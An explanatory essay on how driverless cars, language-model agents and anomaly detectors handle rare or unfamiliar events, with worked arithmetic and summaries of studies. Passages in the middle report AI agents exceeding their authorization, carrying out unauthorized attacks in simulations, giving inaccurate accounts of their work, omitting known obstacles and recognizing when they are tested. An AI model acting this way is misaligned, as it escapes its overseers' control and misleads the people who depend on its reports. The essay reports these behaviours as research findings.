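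Suppose a much simplified driving program gives each manoeuvre a penalty and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty. Staying in its lane near some other hazard carries a penalty of 5 points, and moving into a closed lane carries 20. If the program puts the chance that the next lane is closed at 100%, it stays where it is. If it gives the cones too little weight and puts the chance at 10%, the expected penalty for moving over is only 2, so it moves. Training on more pictures of cones could help with this failure of recognition. Now suppose that engineers, or the training data, had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 3. The program would move over even if it put the chance of a closure at 100%. More pictures of cones would not change that, and someone would have to correct the penalty.

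Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane can also make up for weak recognition of closures. With a penalty of 20 points, the program stays out of a lane if it estimates the chance of a closure at more than 25%. With 60 points, the threshold drops to about 8%. But the program will then also avoid many open lanes with a stray cone beside them. Avoiding them can be dangerous in fast traffic.

Rarity may still have contributed, because closures vary in layout, and a gap between cones next to another hazard is less common than a construction zone in general. The traffic break is a better example of an unusual event. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he met after moving to California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with flashing lights probably did not want to be passed. His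 general knowledge about police was enough for a situation he had never seen, much as Schank and Abelson expected plans to work where no script applied.

### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state safety officials. In Smart Cities Dive's report on the IIHS study, he argues that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a single viral video. This is good advice for working out whether the cars crash less than people overall. But it doesn't settle whether they are safe in a particular situation, because uncommon situations barely affect an average over all driving.

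Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles everywhere. A driverless car has 1.2 on ordinary roads but 12 in unusual situations, three times the human rate. If those situations make up 1% of its mileage, its average is

0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 12 = 1.31

crashes per million miles, still 67% below the human rate. Someone who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect a problem. The arithmetic is the same as for training, where an error on a rare event barely changes the average loss.

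The published averages are even less informative about closed freeway lanes, because they exclude freeways. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents in October and November involved a collision, but that is weak evidence of safety. If each incident had carried a 10% risk of a collision, the chance of having none in all 11 would still have been about 31% (0.9¹¹). The true risk may be much lower, since the cars' sensors help them avoid people and objects in a closed lane, but 11 incidents are too few to tell.

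Such incidents keep appearing in the news because the fleet drives so many miles. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with over 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles per lifetime. It reports that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, which is more than four lifetimes. An event that a person would encounter once in a lifetime of driving therefore happens to the fleet several times a week.

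In 2020, Waymo's driverless cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix, so an event that occurs once in a million miles had about a 7% chance of happening to them that year. At 4 million miles a week, it happens about 208 times a year. If the cars handle it correctly 99% of the time, they still fail about twice a year, and at 90% they fail about 21 times. The cars could have become much better at handling such events since 2020 and still fail more often, because they meet so many more of them. NHTSA reasoned similarly about the school buses. Because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before the one in the news.

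Several Waymo cars sometimes failed in the same way on the same day, as five did on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three each on 5 and 9 November. Fleet size alone doesn't explain this. The cars run closely related software, so if one misjudges a closure, the next to arrive is likely to do the same, whereas human drivers differ in experience and attention, so a confusing set of cones will usually mislead only some of them. The cars therefore mishandled fewer different situations than there were incidents, but a single badly handled closure can put several cars among road workers before anyone intervenes.

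Shared software also spreads repairs quickly. Waymo installed its November 2025 school bus update across the fleet in 12 days, and nobody can retrain every human driver in a city that fast. The August release that caused the problem had reached the fleet the same way.

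## Do language models cope better with unexpected events?

A driver got through his first traffic break using general knowledge about police. Language models learn from text about police, floods, hospital emergencies and most other things people write about, so they may have the general knowledge that narrower systems lack. Companies increasingly use them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as search engines, files and other programs. Agents run into many small anomalies, such as a missing file, a tool that returns an error or a website with a new layout.

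Suppose someone asks an agent to write up a company's sales for the year, and the file for March is missing. The agent has to notice the gap, find the figures elsewhere, perhaps in a backup, and tell readers where they came from. If there is no backup, it has to stop looking and leave March blank, instead of inventing figures or getting into an account it has no permission to use. Noticing, solving, reporting and stopping are separate abilities, so a model can be excellent at finding backups yet fail to mention that it used one.

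### Why broad training should help

Language models are trained on a wide range of text, so fewer events fall outside their training distribution. Instacart predicted which items would be in stock from records of ordinary shopping, which included no pandemic. A language model trained at the same time would have had accounts of the 1918 influenza, wartime rationing and panic buying before hurricanes in its training data, so a pandemic would be a rare event for it rather than a new one. Breadth similarly helped FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones in one ocean after it was trained on strong cyclones in another.

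Language models can also use information that arrives after training. A model generates each word from all the text it has been given, called its context. If the context includes the sentence "the red lever opens the left door", the model can act on it at the next step without any change to its parameters. An agent's context also records what the agent has tried and what happened, so the agent can guess how an unfamiliar thing works, test the guess and revise it. This is why engineers are trying language models as monitors for robots and as agents that repair computer systems.

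Language models are trained on such a broad range of text that it is hard to test whether they cope better with unexpected events. Weather researchers can look up the hottest day in a model's training data, but it is hard to check that trillions of words contain nothing like a given situation. A good answer to a strange question may come from reasoning or from a similar question in the training text. A fair test therefore needs situations invented for the purpose.

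### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released such a test in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and then achieve it. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The strongest language models all scored below 1%. The highest score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

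The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A total under 1% therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model completed under 1% of the levels. However, the foundation planned to stop runs at five times the human number of actions, and a level completed just within that limit would still score 4%. With such a limit, a total below 1% means that a model left most of the test unfinished.

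In May the foundation analysed 160 runs by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how both repeatedly mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its actions as a result. FRUMP made much the same mistake when it read a report of a bomb test as a report of war. In another game, Opus 4.7 discovered by the fourth step that one action turned a container, and by the sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

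Scores then rose quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The next big step was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% on the adapted setup.

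Between turns, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. With these changes, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% on the standard setup. Much of this model's remaining difficulty was therefore in keeping track of its earlier work rather than in understanding the games.

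An adapted setup could give a model the answers. Researchers at Duke University had found that, with a hand-built strategy, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the strategy's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, rejects setups that contain knowledge about the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as he explained in a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The features in OpenAI's adapted setup are general ones.

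With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were and which moves had to follow. In a separate setup that let it run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs to handle combat and moving guards as it met them, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

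This is strong evidence that the best language models can solve unfamiliar problems, and it overturns what the same test seemed to show in March. But the games suit a problem solver in ways that ordinary work does not. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. People can solve every game, so a player never has to conclude that a task is impossible. A player also knows from the start that everything is unfamiliar, whereas in the case of the missing March file, the other eleven files are where they should be.

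### A failure in the middle of a routine

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, tested how three small language models respond when a tool that usually works returns an invalid result, such as one with a wrong checksum (a number that programs use to detect corrupted data). The models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, have roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each, few enough to run on a laptop. They called the same tool repeatedly. Mao set the failure rate at eight levels, from one call in 5 to one in 10,000, and varied when the models had to explain a failure and whether they were told about it.

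The runs were too short to reliably include failures at the lowest failure rates. A run had at most 50 calls, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of no failure in 50 calls is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. In the first experiment, none of the 90 runs at the three lowest rates contained a failure. Mao therefore added runs with exactly one guaranteed failure each. To make that failure look rare, Mao included in the context a note about thousands of earlier successes, followed by a block of written-out successful calls.

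Mao then read the explanations from 72 of these runs. In three of these runs per model, the model had to explain the result immediately, without being told of a failure. Qwen described the wrong checksum accurately in two of its three runs but then wrote that nothing unusual had happened or that the result was expected, and it hedged in the third. Llama called the result unusual in two of three runs, and Mistral hedged in all three. When Mao's program reported the failure, all three models called it unusual every time.

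The announcement worked only when the models explained the failure soon after it. In other runs, they gave their explanation some calls later, at the end of a batch, or with a reminder of the preceding run of successes. Qwen treated the failure as normal in 17 of these 18 runs, although the program had announced the failure in half of them. Llama explicitly called it unusual only in the end-of-batch explanations, in four of six runs.

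So a model can notice the detail that makes an event anomalous and still not classify the event as an anomaly. For someone relying on the agent, this is hardly better than missing the detail, because the agent still reports that all is well. But the study gives no good evidence that rarer failures are easier to dismiss. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations averaged 28 words at a failure rate of 1 in 20 and 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates, but individual answers varied so much that the trend was not statistically significant. Mao had also forbidden the models to recompute the checksum, which is the obvious way to check.

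Three runs per model are too few to estimate how often even these models make the mistake, and results from small models carry over poorly to large ones. GPT-6 Astra tended to check its predictions against the game, which suggests that the strongest models are better at catching discrepancies, at least when they expect surprises. Mao's result is a reason to test larger models for the same failure, but it doesn't establish that they have it.

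### Leaving out what nobody asked about

There is more evidence about reporting, including from larger models. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and a second, potentially life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lungs and heart). Four models received each description with three different instructions. When asked for all clinically significant findings, they reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the dangerous finding in 53% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, GPT-4o mini in 9% and GPT-4o in 8%. When told to report only the nodule and nothing else, none of the models reported the dangerous finding.

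That last result is weak evidence of a fault, since the models did as they were told. Shin answers that instructions make people miss things too. In a well-known experiment, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The behaviour is comparable, but the response to the request for a nodule work-up is better evidence of a fault, even without the comparison. That request didn't forbid anything, and a doctor who ordered the work-up would certainly want to hear about a tension pneumothorax.

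The models could recognize the dangerous findings they omitted, since they reported the same findings when the question was open. In 69% to 75% of cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the nodule work-up but left out the dangerous finding, so an ordinary test that graded only the work-up would have missed the problem.

The breadth of the answer seems to affect whether a model reports the danger. In a subset of 24 cases, asking one narrow question about the nodule cut reporting from 100% to nearly zero and produced the shortest answers. With three questions, the answers were longer and Haiku went back to mentioning the danger in 88% of cases, but the two OpenAI models still never did.

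The dangerous conditions in these descriptions are in every radiology textbook, so they test whether models report a known danger more than how they handle an unfamiliar one. Shin's image experiment comes closer to testing an out-of-distribution event. It used 12 pictures, nearly all chest X-rays, with a yellow star or a faint disc pasted over the lung. When asked to describe everything they saw, the models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of images. When asked to count ribs, Haiku and Sonnet mentioned it about half the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did.

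Larger and newer models didn't reliably do better. In June 2026, Shin gave the 24 text cases to three more powerful models. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, never reported the dangerous finding when its instructions were about the nodule, though it ran out of room to answer so often that only nine cases were usable for the ordinary work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, including 96% when the instructions explicitly banned other findings and safety warnings. These results are evidence that a model can have this ability, but that general capability doesn't guarantee it. Shin suggests that companies weigh obedience and safety warnings differently in training. Better models than these now exist, so the percentages are out of date, though the distinction between general capability and this ability may still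 hold.

A second model can make up for the omissions. Shin gave Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding that the reports had left out. It caught all 24, but it also raised 3 unnecessary alerts on 24 similar cases without a second danger. That false alert rate would be a problem in routine screening. If 100 of 10,000 scans had a hidden danger, a checker with the same rate that caught all 100 would also raise about 1,240 false alerts, so only 7% of its alerts would be correct.

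Current models have a related problem with obstacles in their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had already noticed them. This is the best evidence that better problem solving doesn't automatically bring better reporting, because it comes from a model that had just solved every game in ARC-AGI-3.

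The omission matters because readers can't repair a gap they don't know about. If an agent noticed 99% of missing files but reported only half of those, it would tell users about fewer than half of the gaps, however good its substitutes were. People can see a driverless car among road workers, but a sales report with an undisclosed guess for March looks like any other.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to report obstacles is a more general remedy than a new script was for FRUMP, because its writer doesn't need to foresee the obstacle. It is less clear whether the instruction works as well outside tests. The safety report also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a missing file as part of a test may report it more carefully than it would in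 ordinary use.

### Giving up on an impossible task

Stopping is hard to train because it conflicts with persistence. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, and 90 of them have a legitimate way around. An agent that never gives up gets past those 90, but at the other 10 it may invent a result or do something nobody authorized. An agent that gives up at every obstacle avoids those 10 failures but abandons 90 tasks it could have finished. To do better than both, an agent has to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, as the Waymo in the flooded street had to tell a large puddle from deep water.

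OpenAI has tested how its models cope with difficult or impossible tasks. It modelled the test on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and switched off the protections it uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorized to work on in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's launch page for Astra. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one test, and Astra's true rate may not be zero. Even 100 cases without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

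Other tests were less encouraging. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The progress was also easy to lose. In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult. Mint describes OpenAI's choice as one between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority.

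An agent can reduce delays by stopping only part of its work. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, so it could finish the other eleven months while someone looks for the March file. If nobody replies, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions where it can, but OpenAI says it waits when a decision is consequential. The agent still has to judge which decisions are consequential, which is hardest when it has misunderstood the situation.

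## How can a system detect that something is unusual?

A system that misclassifies its situation may keep operating as usual, so engineers often add a separate detector. The detector gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually have plenty of ordinary examples to build it from, few anomalies, and no examples of events that nobody has thought of. So they have to choose some measurable sign of strangeness and hope that unfamiliar events will show it.

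### An unsure classifier

The cheapest score comes from a classifier that the system already has. For each class k, the classifier calculates a number called a logit, f_k, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and 1 minus that value can serve as the anomaly score. If a picture has logits of 10 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 88% and the score is 0.12. A picture with logits of 2 and 0 gets the same score, because only the difference between the logits matters. The energy score, which *BootOOD* (2025) describes in terms of the "log-sum-exp" of the logits, also takes their size into account:

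E = −ln(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The energy is −10.1 for the picture with logits of 10 and 8, and −2.1 for the other. If ordinary pictures usually have energies near −10, the other picture stands out, although the classifier is equally confident about both.

Li and colleagues object that being unsure which familiar class an input belongs to is different from being unsure whether it belongs to any of them. A photograph of a cat beside a dog is familiar but hard to label with one word. They tested this with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured detection by the AUROC, which is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one. When the familiar photographs each fitted several classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5.

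Confident mistakes are more dangerous because a check for low confidence misses them. On pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the 1,000 classes, the classifiers were about as confident as on familiar pictures, so using confidence to tell the two apart was close to guessing. Li and colleagues also set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. At those thresholds, confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures, on average across 14 classifiers and several sets of them.

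A more accurate classifier doesn't reliably make a better detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 networks that had the same design but were trained in different ways. Accuracy on familiar pictures poorly predicted how well the methods detected unfamiliar ones, and many methods that worked after standard training did worse after other kinds. Engineers who retrain a classifier therefore need to test its detector again, even if the classifier has improved.

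### Distance from familiar examples

Before it calculates logits, a network turns each input into a list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far an input's features, z, lie from those of familiar examples. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the average features of each class, μ_c, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

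D = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the nearest class average by 2 units in the first feature has a score of 2²/2² = 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by 2 units in the second feature instead, its score is 2²/0.5² = 16.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, which the network had never seen. The AUROC was 0.537, so a dog scored as more unusual than a familiar picture only slightly more than half the time. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', which is unsurprising because the network only had to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. It could do that by detecting fur, for example, which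 dogs also have.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has to use the right ones. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most informative combinations of features for a detector, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so engineers who don't know what kind of event is coming can't choose them in advance.

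The same problem can occur with data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on programs that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector built without examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Simple classifiers trained with labels averaged about 0.54, which suggests the features usually contained little information about which materials were unfamiliar.

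### Can more training solve the problem?

Confidence scores measure how uncertain a classifier is, and distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are. Li and colleagues argue that engineers want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and that neither score measures this. They tested several common remedies, and none removed the mismatch.

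One way to detect unusual inputs is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another way is to train the classifier to report low confidence on a large collection of odd pictures. This improved detection on most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures, such as noisy ones. A car with that training might become worse at recognizing pedestrians in fog.

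Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But the networks agree more as they train on more familiar data, so the warning weakens even though unfamiliar events remain just as possible. Larger networks trained on more varied data generally detect unusual events better. But on a hard test with new classes similar to the familiar ones, any detector using the features of even the largest network Li and colleagues tried would have an error of over 5%.

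*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) replies that some poor results come from faulty tests, and presents this point as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. In one test, a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the data used to train the network and fit the detector included memos, so the detector correctly gave them low scores for unfamiliarity. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

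The corrected tests still supported part of the original argument. In 19 settings, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of both groups separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. When the unfamiliar class was online posts about Macintosh hardware, for example, the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.88. But plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86 to 0.94 on four kinds of document. So a detector can work well on a new class if the network happens to have learned features that distinguish that class, but the experiments by Li and colleagues show why nobody can rely on this.

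### An improbable input

A generative model learns how probable different inputs are, instead of how to classify them, so a natural anomaly score is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability, or probability density, that the model gives the input x. Other detectors use a network trained to compress ordinary inputs into a few numbers and rebuild the originals. Their score is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the input and the rebuilt version. If three temperature sensors read 20, 21 and 20 degrees and the network rebuilds these as 20, 20 and 20, the error is 1. If the readings are 20, 35 and 20 and the network returns 21, 22 and 21, the error is 171. This method works only if the network rebuilds unusual inputs badly, which its training doesn't guarantee.

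A less obvious weakness of likelihood is that generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this happened. For example, suppose 90% of a restaurant's guests pay by card, independently of each other. The most probable sequence of 100 payments is 100 card payments, because each payment is more likely to be by card. Any particular sequence with 90 card and 10 cash payments is about 3.5 billion times less probable. Yet a run of 100 card payments should happen only about once in 38,000 times, so it may be a sign that the cash drawer is jammed. A detector that looks for improbable sequences would miss it, because it is the most probable sequence.

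Bayes' rule explains what is missing. The probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 as just as strange as 2, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives every higher value a lower likelihood and reaches 0.92, the best possible. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real image features, where detection improved as they made the model of familiar pictures less accurate.

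### A controlled false alarm rate

Whatever the score, engineers need to know how high is unusually high. Conformal p-values answer this by comparing a new score with the scores of n ordinary cases that played no part in building the detector:

p = (1 + number of ordinary cases with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 such cases and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the new case is ordinary and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the chance that p is 0.005 or lower is at most 0.5%. An alarm that goes off whenever p is at most 0.01 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1%, even if the score is a bad one.

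The guarantee doesn't cover missed anomalies. A score that returned random numbers would keep its false alarm rate at 1% but detect only 1% of anomalies. Very low false alarm rates also require a lot of data, because the smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 ordinary cases. After a lasting shift like the pandemic, ordinary cases no longer come from the same source as those already collected, so engineers have to collect new ones.

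### An unexpected next step

Some anomalies consist of ordinary events in the wrong order. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) detects such anomalies in computer logs, the records that programs write of what they do. It first removes the details that vary, so that "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes a message type with a blank for the number. A neural network trained on normal logs then uses the last h messages to estimate the probability that each type comes next. DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual message's type is not among the g most probable.

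The same method could monitor the restaurant visit. Suppose the network looks at the last two events, g is 2, and a party enters, sits down, orders, eats and leaves:

| Step | Event | What the network expected, given the two events before | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter | (too little history) | – |
| 2 | Sit down | (too little history) | – |
| 3 | Order | Order 95%, leave 4% | No |
| 4 | Eat | Eat 90%, complain 7% | No |
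| 5 | Leave | Pay 85%, order again 12%, leave 2% | Yes |

Leaving is a normal event, but here it comes before paying. The detector would miss this with g set to 3, and with g set to 1 it would raise an alarm for everyone who orders dessert. Another weakness is that the method uses only the ranking and ignores the probabilities. A party that sat down and left at once would cause no alarm, although the network gave this a probability of just 4%.

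In a real example from Du and colleagues, a cloud system was deleting a virtual machine, a simulated computer. After the system logged that it had destroyed the machine, DeepLog predicted a message about deleting the machine's files, but an error message appeared instead. Engineers could tell from the alarm's position in the log that the fault had occurred during the clean-up. DeepLog also compares numbers in the messages, such as how long a step took, with a forecast.

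Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on logs from HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines. They trained it on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the total. Each session followed one block of data. DeepLog's F-measure, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies detected), was 96%. It raised false alarms on about 0.15% of normal sessions. A much simpler method, which only counted how often one message type followed another, had an F-measure of 94%.

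The choice of g mattered because one message outside the network's top g predictions is enough to flag a whole session. The network's top prediction was right for 88.9% of normal messages. The average HDFS session has about 19 messages, so with g set to 1, only 0.889¹⁹, or 11%, of normal sessions would pass without a false alarm if such errors were independent. With g set to 5, 99.8% of normal messages were among the top predictions, and about 96% of normal sessions would pass on the same assumption. Du and colleagues used g = 9, so nearly a third of the 29 message types counted as normal at any point.

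DeepLog did much worse on logs from BlueGene/L, a supercomputer whose message types changed over time. After training on the first 1% of the normal messages, it wrongly flagged 40.1% of the later ones. When Du and colleagues simulated a user who reported every false alarm so that DeepLog could learn from it, the rate fell to 1.7%. In a log of this size, that still left about 74,000 false alarms for the user to report.

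### Are the tests too easy?

Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, retested DeepLog and four other neural detectors on four sets of logs and concluded that the problem "has not been solved yet". Earlier studies had reported F-measures above 90% for all five. But a few wrong labels or badly processed messages made the detectors less accurate, as did dividing the logs into shorter sequences. Some earlier tests had also shuffled the logs before splitting them into training and test data, so a detector could train on messages written after the ones it was tested on.

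Simple rules do about as well as neural networks on these tests. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined six sets of logs and found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events. Their published code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes a detector that ignores order and compares only how many messages of each type a session contains. It caught 16,674 of the 16,838 anomalous HDFS sessions and raised 1,373 false alarms. Its F-measure was about 96%, the same as DeepLog's. On the BlueGene/L logs, flagging every message type absent from the training data gave an F-measure above 99%. But that rule had an advantage because its training messages came from random points across the whole period.

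*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such advantages matter. HDFS sessions are so repetitive that 575,061 of them contain only 589 different combinations of message counts. After a random split, 99.95% of test sessions had the same counts as some training session. Xiao and colleagues then made a stricter split in which no combination appeared in both the training and test sets. For the BlueGene/L logs, they trained on the first 70% of the period and tested on the rest.

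Xiao and colleagues scored six classifiers by average precision. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of anomalies in the data. A network similar in type to DeepLog's fell from 0.999 to 0.627 on HDFS, with large differences between repeated runs. On BlueGene/L it fell from 0.946 to 0.236, where a random ranking would have scored about 0.10. These results are strong evidence that high scores on shuffled logs are a poor guide to how a detector will handle new behaviour. They are only indirect evidence about DeepLog, because this network, unlike DeepLog's, was trained on labelled anomalies.

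The classifier that scored highest on the later BlueGene/L logs, at 0.676, used the words in each message. Of the 2,746 message types, 1,222 first appeared in the test period, and a network that identifies types only by number has to treat all of these as the same unknown type. Words can link a new type to known ones, but 418 of the new types contained no word in the classifier's vocabulary.

Researchers disagree about which detectors benefit from shuffled data. Le and Zhang found the problem in detectors like DeepLog, which learn from normal logs. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, found it in classifiers trained on labelled anomalies but not in the four simple unlabelled methods they tested. They ran 672 combinations of methods and settings on seven sets of logs, and no combination was best on all seven. A detector that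 learns from unlabelled logs can't distinguish a fault from behaviour that is just rare, so removing anomalies from the training data could help, but someone has to find them first.

### When is detection possible at all?

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar examples alone. They added that some of the proofs' conditions may not hold in practice.

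No detector can always be right if the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. However many familiar examples a detector has seen, unfamiliar inputs could still lie between them, and the detector can't tell from the examples where.

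A system can learn to detect unusual cases if there is a minimum gap between them and the familiar ones. Suppose a restaurant's soup is always between 60 and 80 degrees, and faulty batches are always more than 5 degrees outside that range. A detector given only the size of the gap and the recorded temperatures of good batches can accept any temperature within 5 degrees of a recorded one. It will never accept a faulty batch, and it will reject fewer good ones as the records accumulate. Records at 65 and 75 degrees are enough to cover the whole range. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that the number of examples needed has a fixed limit if the familiar region is limited in size, but not in general. They also found that detection can be learned without a minimum gap if the probabilities vary smoothly enough.

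Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work on standard tests because the test data have convenient properties, such as a gap between typical and unusual cases. Such a gap is plausible for a delivery robot, which is very different from any human guest. Record-breaking heat has no such gap, since a day at 40.1 degrees is almost the same as one at 39.9. The gap also has to exist in whatever the detector measures. Dogs and cats are different animals, but they overlapped in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

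### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Let π be the share of cases that are anomalous, s the sensitivity (the share of anomalies detected, which log researchers call recall) and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 case in 100,000 is anomalous, and a detector flags 99% of anomalies and 1% of ordinary cases. In ten million cases, it catches 99 of the 100 anomalies, but it also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 ordinary cases. Only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is correct.

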